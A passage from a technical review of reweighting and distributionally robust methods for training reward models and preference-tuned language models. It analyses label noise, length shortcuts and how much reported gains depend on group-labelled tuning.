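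RW-DPO held up well as noise increased, even though it down-weighted only 30% to 31% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the others. At most half of the comparisons it down-weighted were ones the researchers had flipped. Some of the rest were probably errors already in UltraFeedback, though the experiment can't show how many were hard but correctly labeled. Fein and colleagues had found a length effect in the reward model that judged the win rates.

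Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn the weighting rule instead of setting it in advance. For each comparison, a small network takes the margin and the sum of the two responses' rewards and outputs a weight. To train this network without clean labels, they translate the prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged. They then adjust the weights so that training on the weighted data makes the model's confident preferences agree across the two versions of each prompt.

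Their theory shows that correcting for label noise does the opposite of upweighting errors. If people prefer a response 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the recorded preference is 74%. By their formula, recovering the original margin requires giving the majority label about 3.2 times the weight of the minority label. JTT would instead give the minority label more weight, because a model that predicts the majority preference counts those labels as errors.

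The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two tasks, summarization and dialogue. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave untouched comparisons an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33, and the resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 61.6% of cases. The separation was much weaker on dialogue, where the average weights were 0.54 and 0.39 with 20% flipped, and 0.52 and 0.50 with 40% flipped. A fixed rule that weighted each comparison by p did about as well as the learned network in some settings and clearly worse in others. On summaries with 30% flipped, the fixed rule's win rate was 61.5% and the network's was 61.1%.

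Neither method would protect a real minority from being mistaken for noise. RW-DPO's weights depend only on the margin, so any of the 300 neglected comparisons gets the same weight as a wrong label, among the 1,900, with the same margin. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the method was meant to undo them. A group of people whose preferences actually reversed with that feature would produce the same data.

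A shortcut makes this worse, because RW-DPO takes its first judgements from an ordinary DPO model. If that model favours longer responses, the labels it contradicts most strongly are those where a shorter response won, and RW-DPO reduces their weight. More generally, Luo and colleagues note that a minority of labels flipped in a consistent pattern can mislead the first model, and that their method then stays near the wrong answer.

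Qu and colleagues' consistency test has a related weakness, because back-translation changes the prompt but leaves both responses at their original lengths. A model that always prefers the longer response therefore gives the same answer both times and passes. The sum of rewards could in principle help the network recognise an unusual kind of comparison, but Qu and colleagues tested only random label flips, which don't belong to any group.

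## Do the gains survive large networks and tuning without group labels?

Most of the methods described so far change how much weight each comparison gets in training. But a large network trained for long enough can fit every comparison whatever its weight, so the weights may make almost no difference. The published gains also depend on settings that researchers chose using group labels, which pooled data don't have.

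### Why weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies any method that gives each example a weight at every training step and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes Group DRO, most other forms of DRO and the second stage of JTT. Ordinary training is the case with equal weights.

Their proof is simplest for a linear model with a squared-error loss. Suppose the model has more parameters than training examples, and no example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others. Each gradient step then moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the feature vectors. Changing the weights doesn't change the set of points these steps can reach from a given start. Exactly one point in that set fits all the training examples, so if the training error falls to zero, every choice of weights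 ends at that point.

Reward models need a different argument. As Zhao points out, training one is logistic regression on differences in reward, and the logistic loss reaches zero only when the margins are infinite. If a model can rank every training comparison correctly, its parameters keep growing during training and only their direction converges. That direction determines the ranking because it fixes how much each feature counts relative to the others. Zhai and colleagues prove that for linear models it approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. The maximum-margin direction doesn't depend on how the training comparisons are weighted.

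The proof assumes a small learning rate, long training and example weights that settle at positive values. CVaR keeps giving the easiest examples zero weight, so the logistic result doesn't strictly apply to it. The squared-error result does apply if the training error reaches zero.

An example with two comparisons shows how the weights lose their effect. In the first comparison, the chosen response is one unit longer and the two responses are equally good. In the second, the chosen response is one unit better and the lengths are equal. The reward is a × length + b × quality, so the margins are a and b. With equal weights, a and b grow together. The table shows what happens if the first comparison has weight 1 and the second has weight 10, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

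| Training time | a (length) | b (quality) | b / a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 152 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 22,035 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.2 |

The gap between b and a settles at ln 10, or 2.3, while both keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1, as with equal weights. Suppose the model ranks a new pair in which one response is a unit longer and the other is half a unit better. It ranks the better response higher only while b is more than twice a, which is true in the first two rows and false in the last two. The ratio also converges very slowly, and would reach 1.1 only after a training time of about 10 billion.

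These two comparisons don't conflict, so the model can fit both. In the 1,000 comparisons from the first section, length and quality can't explain every choice, so the loss has a minimum at finite margins, and changing the weights moves that minimum permanently. But a large network can use other details to tell the comparisons apart and memorise the exceptions, and then the effect of the weights fades again.

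Zhai and colleagues prove that, with squared error, the predictions of a reweighted neural network and an ordinary one become arbitrarily close as the networks get wider. With the logistic loss, they prove a similar result only for networks with a penalty on large parameters. If such a network still fits its training data closely, it gives the same answers as a maximum-margin solution wherever that solution is confident. For reweighting to change the result, the penalty therefore has to be large enough to make the training fit noticeably worse. In a demonstration with six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a penalty of 0.1, but different ones with a penalty of 10.

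Changing the loss can also preserve the effect of the weights. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work with a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss falls as 1/Δ in the two-comparison example, b / a settles at the cube root of 10, or about 2.2, however long training lasts. Their results also suggest that starting from a better-trained network or collecting more data could help, since the final model depends on the starting point and the examples. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Zhai (2025) still concludes that reweighting usually doesn't work as expected.

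### Do reward models train for long enough?

Reward models are large enough. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one with 72 billion parameters. But its developers trained it for only one pass over the data, with a learning rate of 0.000002, after finding that longer schedules gave worse results. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian-language model, also reports a single pass for preference tuning, with a learning rate of 0.0000001. Malik and colleagues call one pass common practice but note that several recent projects got strong results with two or more, so they tried one, two and three passes among the 120 reward models they trained. In the 2026 experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues, accuracy on unseen comparisons was highest after the first of three passes.

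In a single pass, every comparison is new to the model when training reaches it, so the model's errors at that point resemble its errors on test data, which were around 30% in that experiment. The theorem requires a perfect fit, so it doesn't show that reweighting fails for reward models trained this way. Their fit is closer to the early rows of the table, where the weights still matter. But the theorem suggests that the effect of the weights would fade with more passes.

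Noisy labels also delay a perfect fit, because a network has to memorise them one by one. When people disagree about the same pair, a perfect fit is impossible, and the weights keep their effect on that pair. Some developers train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen network. This limits how much the model can memorise, but adapters often have millions of parameters, more than most preference datasets have comparisons, so a perfect fit may still be possible.

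JTT is particularly hard to combine with single-pass training because, with λ = 6, one pass over its enlarged dataset includes six copies of each of the comparisons most likely to be mislabelled. Multiplying the loss on those comparisons by six instead avoids the repetition but makes their gradient updates larger.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports that weighting the training data improved reward models on human preferences, though it used separate target datasets to guide the weights. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) is less encouraging about reweighting. In four open-weight language models, it compared reweighting the training examples that most influenced a behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests, with rewriting the responses in those examples. Rewriting had a stronger and more lasting effect on the behaviour.

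*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest test of early stopping and regularisation. They trained image and text classifiers on the four datasets that Liu and colleagues used for JTT, then looked only at models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 9.4 points for ordinary training, 9.9 for JTT, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for fixed weights that balanced the groups. It fell by only 1.5 points when they discarded examples from the larger groups to balance them. Discarding an example stops it from affecting the maximum-margin solution, while even a small positive weight eventually lets it count as much as any other.

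The methods still ended up at different levels, however. Group DRO's lead over ordinary training narrowed only from 7.0 points to 6.1, while the lead from fixed weights fell from 4.9 to 2.3. The text models made only seven passes over their data, so this experiment may have stopped well short of the limit the theorem describes.

### How much do the gains depend on group labels?

Early stopping and regularisation help preserve the effect of the weights, but a developer must choose how much of each to use. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT's stopping time T, multiplier λ and regularisation using worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They then repeated the tuning using average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

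| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, without | Celebrity faces, tuned with group labels | Celebrity faces, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT lost 24 points on the bird dataset and 40 on the face dataset. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, and the theorem predicts that weights lose their effect under those conditions.

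Ordinary training also benefits from group labels, so a fair test must withhold them from every method. Idrissi and colleagues did this, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. The last column of this table subtracts the average drop they report when validation data have no group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|
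| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Classes balanced by weights | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Groups balanced by weights | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Groups balanced by discarding | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT was 0.6 points ahead of ordinary training with group labels for tuning and 3.5 points behind without them. Much of JTT's lead in its own paper may be due to how thoroughly the researchers tuned the baseline. On the celebrity faces, ordinary training scored 47.2% in the JTT paper and 79.7% in this comparison, an increase almost as large as JTT's original gain.

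Tuning with group labels is still standard. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that methods such as JTT and EIIL avoid group labels in training but still use them to choose settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method it compares uses group information to select the final model.

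A few methods do better than others when tuned without group labels. *Just Mix Once* (2022) reports that its method, tuned by average accuracy, came within about five points of JTT tuned with group labels on Waterbirds. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that its method, which restricts the adversary, beat earlier methods when all were tuned by average accuracy, though it did better when tuned with group labels. XRM, which uses cross-mistakes, has the strongest result. In Wang and colleagues' table for the ProME paper, XRM averages 83.1% on three datasets without group labels, while JTT averages 79.0% and AFR 80.4% with group labels for tuning. All of these results are for classification.

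Tuning may not need many labels. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth, or 119 images, and JTT still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR achieved almost all of its improvement on the same dataset with five labelled images. But someone has to know which groups to label, and most researchers using these benchmarks already know the shortcut. Jo and colleagues also assume that the validation labels are correct, which is hard to ensure for human preferences.

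### Do simpler methods work for comparisons?

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their hardest setting, they withheld group labels from both training and validation and tuned the methods by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model predicts worst.

| Worst-group accuracy, no group labels | Average of 12 datasets | Sentence pairs |
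|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| LfF | 52.9% | 57.3% |
| CVaR | 57.8% | 48.2% |
| Focal loss | 57.9% | 62.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced classes | 66.2% | 63.8% |

JTT did about as well as ordinary training, and the other methods that emphasise hard examples did worse. Retraining only the last layer gained 6.3 points on average, but essentially all of that came from four datasets with imbalanced classes: Waterbirds, the celebrity faces and two sets of chest X-rays. On the sentence pairs, which have balanced classes, the best score in the results was 66.8%, 0.4 points above ordinary training.

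The simple baselines that did best without group labels have no direct equivalent for reward models, because comparisons have no class imbalance. A developer could instead balance a suspected shortcut, such as response length. If the longer response won 600 of 1,000 comparisons, discarding 200 of those 600 would make length uninformative and keep 80% of the data. If it won 900, the developer would have to discard 800. The developer would also have to identify the shortcut first, and balancing it can leave others in place.

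The data used to retrain the last layer also matters. In one of ProME's tests, Wang and colleagues kept the same network and refitted its last layer on group-balanced data. On Waterbirds, the result was 73.8% with the training data and 92.5% with the validation data. On the celebrity faces, the two results differed by less than two points. The smallest training group has 56 examples in Waterbirds and 1,387 in the faces, so a developer with very few examples of a neglected group may need new ones.

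The rule that Yang and colleagues used to choose settings doesn't carry over to comparisons either. On six of their datasets, they compared several rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy left it 15.0 points below. When comparisons are in random order, both "classes" have the same expected accuracy, so the first rule is effectively the same as the second.

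The loss for reward models may be well below 15 points, though. By the paper's classification, four of the six datasets have imbalanced classes. The overall-accuracy rule led to losses of 13.7 to 30.9 points on those four, and of 5.1 and 1.9 points on the other two. Two datasets are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that much of the loss came from neglecting a rare class.

### What could a reward-model developer tune on instead?

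A developer could hold out a separately collected source of comparisons and choose the model that is most accurate on it. This works only if the shortcut predicts preferences less accurately than quality does in that source. In the first section's example, the longer response won 95% of comparisons in source A and 85% in source B. A length-only model is 85% accurate on B and a quality-only model is 80% accurate, so a developer who held out B would still choose the length-only model.

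Choosing the model whose accuracy differs least between the two sources would favour quality here, since its accuracy is 80% in both. The rule also needs a minimum overall accuracy, because a model that guesses at random is equally accurate in both sources, and nothing in the data determines that minimum.

Inferred groups can also replace group labels in validation. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters training images by visual features, applies the same clusters to the validation images and tunes for performance on the worst cluster. It reports good results on image datasets. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that on one dataset, tuning with inferred labels was little better than choosing a model at random, possibly because the tool that inferred them had detected a different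 shortcut. Even with the true labels, models with similar validation scores sometimes had noticeably different test scores.

Groups inferred from errors are especially risky for preference data. If the 10,000 comparisons in the earlier example were a validation set, the inferred group would be the reference model's 2,200 errors, made up of 300 neglected cases and 1,900 wrong labels. A perfect reward model would agree with the recorded choice in all 300 neglected cases and none of the 1,900 mislabeled ones, so its accuracy on this group would be 14%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Tuning for worst-group accuracy would therefore select a random model over a perfect one.

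Benchmarks that score each category separately, such as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, avoid that problem because their developers have checked the answers and defined the groups. Someone tuning a reward model could choose the settings with the best score in the worst category, but that score would no longer be an independent test.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good settings and tests each on a category of 150 prompts where the true accuracy is 50%. Each score would have a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 scores would be about 9 points too high on average. Because similar models tend to fail on the same prompts, the real excess would be smaller, though not zero.

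Tuning on half of a benchmark's prompts and reporting results on the other half removes this luck. But it doesn't show that the method can find unknown shortcuts, because both halves contain the same shortcuts and the developer has learned from the benchmark's categories which groups to protect. A different benchmark, built another way and used only once, is a stronger test. Benchmarks can also influence what goes into the training data. Malik and colleagues say the Skywork preference data was selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks.

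The choice of test can also change how a reward model compares with others. The reward model in *T-pro 2.0* was about as good as existing open models on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2, but it had a clear advantage when the developers used each reward model to pick the best of several responses to difficult prompts.

A developer could also try ProME's selection rule with held-out sources or inferred groups in place of group labels. Wang and colleagues use the labels both to refit each saved version of the network and to choose between the versions, so a poor substitute would affect both steps.

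Another option is to choose a method that needs little tuning and fix its settings in advance. In AFR, γ controls how much extra weight errors get. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that AFR beat ordinary training at every γ they tried between 0 and 30. But this includes γ = 0, where the weights only balance the classes, so part of that advantage would disappear with preference comparisons. Label noise further narrows the range of safe values. In the earlier example with 20% wrong labels, any γ above 2.3 reversed the model's preferences.

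## What happened when these methods were tried on language-model preferences?

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers. When researchers tried similar methods on language-model preferences, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the gains were small or did not carry over from one model to another. In the most direct test, training a reward model with DRO and no group labels raised its average RewardBench score by 0.6 points but lowered its accuracy in the category where it was already weakest.

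### A reward model trained against the worst case

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) used DRO with total-variation distance to train reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of several preference datasets. For each batch, a solver found the weights that gave the highest loss without moving more than ρ of the total weight, and they then took a gradient step on the weighted loss.

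This moves weight from the easiest comparisons to the hardest one. The researchers used batches of 16 comparisons per processor. If the solver handled one such batch at a time, ρ = 0.2 raised the hardest comparison's share of the weight from 6% to 26% and gave the three easiest no weight.

The stated aim is to protect against changes in the prompts users write. But the weights depend on the loss for the whole comparison, including its label, so the adversary can also put more weight on comparisons that were rated wrongly.

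The table shows RewardBench accuracy. The figures for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model are averages of five runs, while those for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model have no error bars.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary training | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 2B, ρ = 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
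| 2B, ρ = 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 2B, ρ = 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 2B, ρ = 1 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |
| 7B, ordinary training | 97.5% | 61.4% | 86.8% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| 7B, ρ = 0.2 | 97.5% | 56.1% | 86.9% | 74.6% | 78.8% |
| 7B, ρ = 0.4 | 90.8% | 46.3% | 83.4% | 56.0% | 69.1% |

On the 2B model at ρ = 0.2, DRO raised the average by 0.6 points, about one standard error, and reasoning by 4.6 points, about 1.9 standard errors. It lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard, the weakest category, by 2.5 points. That loss is about 3.5 standard errors, which makes it the best-supported of the three changes. The 7B model also lost accuracy on Chat-Hard, by 5.3 points, and its average fell slightly.

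Mandal and colleagues chose ρ = 0.2 using these same RewardBench scores, so even the small gain in the average is probably slightly overstated. A developer without a labelled benchmark would have to choose ρ some other way, and choosing 0.4 instead of 0.2 lowered the score by about 12 points on the 2B model and 10 on the 7B model.

### Did reasoning improve?

The researchers highlight the gain in reasoning and say they don't know why DRO should cause it. Their more detailed results suggest the reward model may not have become better at reasoning.

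RewardBench's reasoning score gives half its weight to one set of mathematics problems and half to six sets of coding problems. In a single run of the 2B model, ρ = 0.2 raised accuracy on the mathematics set by 14 points and average accuracy on the coding sets by only 1. The paper also reports a 23.4-point gain in mathematics, but at ρ = 0.4. Its gains for individual coding sets come from ρ = 0.6 and 0.8, so each is the best of six settings in one run.

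The mathematics score also rose in models that had clearly become worse. The last two rows of the next table come from an experiment that used χ² distance and left out one source of training data.

| Reward model | Mathematics set | Average of six coding sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary training | 47.7% | 82.8% |
| 2B, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7% | 83.9% |
| 7B, ordinary training | 51.0% | 92.0% |
| 7B, ρ = 0.6 | 63.8% | 52.2% |
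| 2B, one source removed, ordinary training | 57.0% | 84.8% |
| 2B, one source removed, χ² radius 0.4 | 64.7% | 21.8% |

In the last row, the model ranks the wrong program above the right one almost four times out of five, but its mathematics score is almost 8 points higher than with ordinary training. A likely explanation is that the right and wrong solutions in the mathematics set differ in some feature, such as style, and DRO changes how the model responds to that feature.

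Accuracy did not improve consistently on two other test sets from outside the training data. The researchers trained 2B models on three versions of the data, one complete and two with a source removed. With ρ = 0.2, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three, with differences ranging from −1.4 to +2.4 points.

### Why large values of ρ failed

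A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why accuracy fell so sharply between ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4. Suppose that raters chose the wrong response in 20% of comparisons, and that the model can't tell these comparisons from the others, so it must use the same margin Δ in favour of the better response in all of them. About 97% of batches of 16 then contain at least one wrong label, and a wrong label has the highest loss in the batch. The adversary therefore raises the share of the weight on wrong labels from 0.2 to roughly 0.2 + ρ, and the best margin is

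Δ = log[(0.8 − ρ) / (0.2 + ρ)].

This is 1.39 with ordinary training, 0.85 at ρ = 0.1, 0.41 at ρ = 0.2 and zero at ρ = 0.3. For any larger ρ, the model minimises its worst-case loss by not ranking the responses. The threshold would be higher if fewer labels were wrong.

Not every run at ρ = 1 collapsed. The standard error of 8.7 points over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, and the paper's detailed results include a run that scored 73.4%, above ordinary training. If that run was one of the five, the other four averaged about 40%. A collapsed model can do worse than guessing if it gives many pairs identical scores and the test counts ties as errors.

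Mandal and colleagues prove that for linear reward models, their algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss if the batches are large enough. For neural networks, they expect it only to reach a point where small changes no longer reduce that loss, and neither outcome implies a better ranking.

### Robust versions of DPO

DRO looked better when Mandal and colleagues applied the same weights to DPO. With the 7B model and ρ = 0.4, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 71.5% on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons, from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT Bench comparisons, and from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH-Alignment, which tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. At the same ρ, the 2B model gained 3.3 points on MT Bench but lost 0.7 points on HHH-Alignment.

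These gains may have little to do with robustness. DRO normally gives up some accuracy on data like the training data in exchange for accuracy elsewhere. But here the 2B model's accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons rose with every increase in ρ, from 60.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.5% at ρ = 1. Ordinary DPO had therefore not reached the best accuracy available even on this kind of data, and the weights may have helped by changing how fast the model learned. The researchers tuned their settings only minimally, so an ordinary DPO run with a better learning rate might have gained as much.

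*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposed two other versions, KLDPO and WDPO. KLDPO guards against the worst distribution within a given KL distance of the training data, which weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss / t). A smaller t makes the weights more extreme. With t = 1, a comparison whose label has a predicted probability of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one at 0.9, and its gradient is already nine times as large under ordinary training. WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another, so it can guard against examples slightly different from any in the training data.

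Two later papers tested these methods against ordinary DPO. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback, which has four ranked responses for each prompt. They damaged some of the training rankings, either by swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured how well each model ranked responses on undamaged data.

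The table shows Kendall's τ for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order. The last two columns use whole rankings instead of single pairs.

| Damage to training rankings | DPO | Mandal and colleagues' DPO | KLDPO | Ordinary listwise | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
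| None | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

On this model, both robust versions of DPO beat ordinary DPO when the rankings were intact or only slightly wrong, and lost to it when the top response was wrong. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they also lost when the rankings were intact. Mandal and colleagues' version beat ordinary DPO in four of the ten conditions, and KLDPO beat it in five. Wu and colleagues had tuned both robust versions on held-out data.

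In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested WDPO on comparisons built from a dataset of emotional text. They measured accuracy on the worst of several groups under five test conditions, one resembling the training data and four with different kinds of shift. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, WDPO beat ordinary DPO in all five, by 2.4 to 6.4 points. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, it did worse than DPO in four of the five, so a gain on one model may not carry over to another.

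### Allowing for wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues' own method doesn't change which comparisons count most. It assumes that any recorded ranking could be wrong, and minimises

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ × (loss on the worst possible ranking).

There are 24 ways to rank four responses, but the algorithm doesn't need to try them all, because the worst ranking always lists the responses from lowest score to highest.

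With only two responses, the worst ranking is the recorded one reversed if the model agrees with the label. Reversing it increases the loss by exactly Δ, so the formula becomes

−log σ(Δ) + ρ × max(Δ, 0).

Jian and Yang derive the same expression as part of their method, TPO. The ordinary loss keeps rewarding larger margins, but the extra term discourages this overconfidence. They prove that the best margin for a single comparison is then log[(1 − ρ) / ρ], or about 2.2 when ρ = 0.1.

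It does not reduce the influence of wrong labels, though, because it applies only where the model agrees with the label. Suppose the labels are wrong in a share ε of otherwise identical comparisons. Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives the better response a probability of (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), as long as this is above one half. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the model still prefers the better response, but with a probability of 72% instead of the 80% it would have with ordinary training.

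The same formula applies to a shortcut such as length. In the 1,000 comparisons from the first section, a model that uses only length would give the longer response a probability of 81% instead of 90%, but would still misrank all 100 comparisons in which the shorter response won.

The robust listwise loss did better than the ordinary one on badly damaged rankings and slightly worse on intact ones. Doubling ρ removed the benefit. When every training ranking put the wrong response on top, the 8B model scored 0.146 with the robust loss at ρ = 0.05, 0.103 with the ordinary loss, and 0.076 with the robust loss at ρ = 0.10.

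Wu and colleagues also tried the method in a setting where the language model writes new responses during training and a fixed reward model ranks them. With four responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer in 28.9% of cases at ρ = 0.05, up from 23.8%. The figure was 24.2% at ρ = 0.02 and 25.8% at ρ = 0.10. The robust loss may have made training less sensitive to errors in the reward model's rankings, but the reward model did not change.

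### Can the reinforcement-learning step provide robustness?

Some researchers have tried to add robustness to the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. A result from Ramesh and colleagues suggests that the benefit of this is limited. They prove that when each prompt states the group's identity, the policy that exactly maximises reward minus the usual KL penalty is the same whether the objective is the average over groups or the worst group.

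The reason is that the exact solution treats each prompt separately. It is the best policy for every prompt, so it is also the best for every group of prompts. A real network doesn't reach the exact solution, and giving difficult prompts more weight may help it get closer. But if the reward model scores the wrong response higher, getting closer makes the policy produce that response more often.

Mandal and colleagues combined their robust reward models with a robust version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the 2B model and ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT Bench. At ρ = 0.2, the value that had looked best for the reward model, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary PPO on both. Because the researchers changed the reward model and the reinforcement learning together, it is unclear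 which change caused the differences.

The 7B results look more impressive but are harder to interpret. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 57.4% on HHH-Alignment and from 31.3% to 57.8% on MT Bench. Ordinary PPO did worse than guessing on both benchmarks, so its training probably failed, and a gain over a failed run is weak evidence of robustness.

### Inferring groups during reinforcement learning

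In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), Zheng, Shen and colleagues inferred groups while training the policy. They were concerned that reinforcement learning concentrates on prompts where high rewards come easily and neglects difficult ones. Their method draws on EIIL but groups the policy's own responses rather than the human comparisons.

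PPO already trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, which is the total reward a response will earn. Zheng and colleagues added a classifier to the critic's last layer that gives each response a probability of belonging to one of two groups. The classifier learns to make the groups' average returns as different as possible, and the policy learns to maximise

average return − c × (variance of the groups' average returns),

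where c sets the strength of the penalty. The two take turns to update.

With two equally large groups whose returns differ by d, the variance is d²/4. The gradient of the objective then weights the lower-return group by (1 + cd)/2 and the higher-return group by (1 − cd)/2. If cd = 0.5, the lower-return group counts three times as much. If cd is greater than 1, the higher-return group's weight is negative, and the policy can improve its objective by writing worse responses for that group.

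The method also multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the probability that the response belongs to the higher-return group, so the policy can change more where returns are low.

Zheng and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For dialogue, they used 161,000 human comparisons from Anthropic about helpful and harmless answers. For summaries, they used Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a human preference between them. The table shows how often human judges preferred the new method's responses to those of two baselines.

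| Compared with | Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed KL penalty | Harmful requests | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| PPO with a fixed KL penalty | Helpful answers | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| PPO with a fixed KL penalty | Summaries | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |
| DPO | Harmful requests | 30.5% | 43.0% | 26.5% |
| DPO | Helpful answers | 30.3% | 55.5% | 13.2% |
| DPO | Summaries | 32.1% | 45.6% | 22.3% |

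The method won more often than it lost in every row. However, its lead over DPO on harmful requests was small, and GPT-4 judged that comparison a draw. The method also did well on prompts from other sources. On news articles, for example, it lost to PPO without a KL penalty in 12.8% of cases, compared with 32.2% on the Reddit posts.

The researchers then removed each part of the method in turn. This table shows the win rate minus the loss rate against PPO with a fixed penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

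| Version | Harmful requests | Helpful answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Without the grouping objective | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |

The grouping objective contributed most of the gain, but the experiment doesn't show that the classifier found meaningful groups. Penalising large differences in return could stabilise training by itself, and the researchers did not test random groups, whereas Creager and colleagues did for EIIL. The win rates are also averages over each task. Zheng and colleagues show that the gap between the two inferred groups narrowed, but they measured it using the reward model's scores.

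Those scores aren't really comparable between prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. A group can have a low average return because its prompts happen to have low constants, even if the policy answers them well. This is a problem for a penalty on differences between groups, which depends on these constants, but not for ordinary reinforcement learning, because a constant that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which response is best.

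The other weakness is that Zheng and colleagues trained the reward model in the ordinary way and then kept it fixed. Suppose it has learned to reward length. On prompts where a brief answer is best, good answers get low scores, so the classifier may put them in the lower-return group. The method then gives those prompts more weight and a weaker KL penalty, and the easiest way for the policy to raise its score is to write more. The method could therefore worsen the shortcut's effect on the neglected cases it was designed to help, but Zheng and colleagues did not test for this.

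### Groups from clusters and groups from labels

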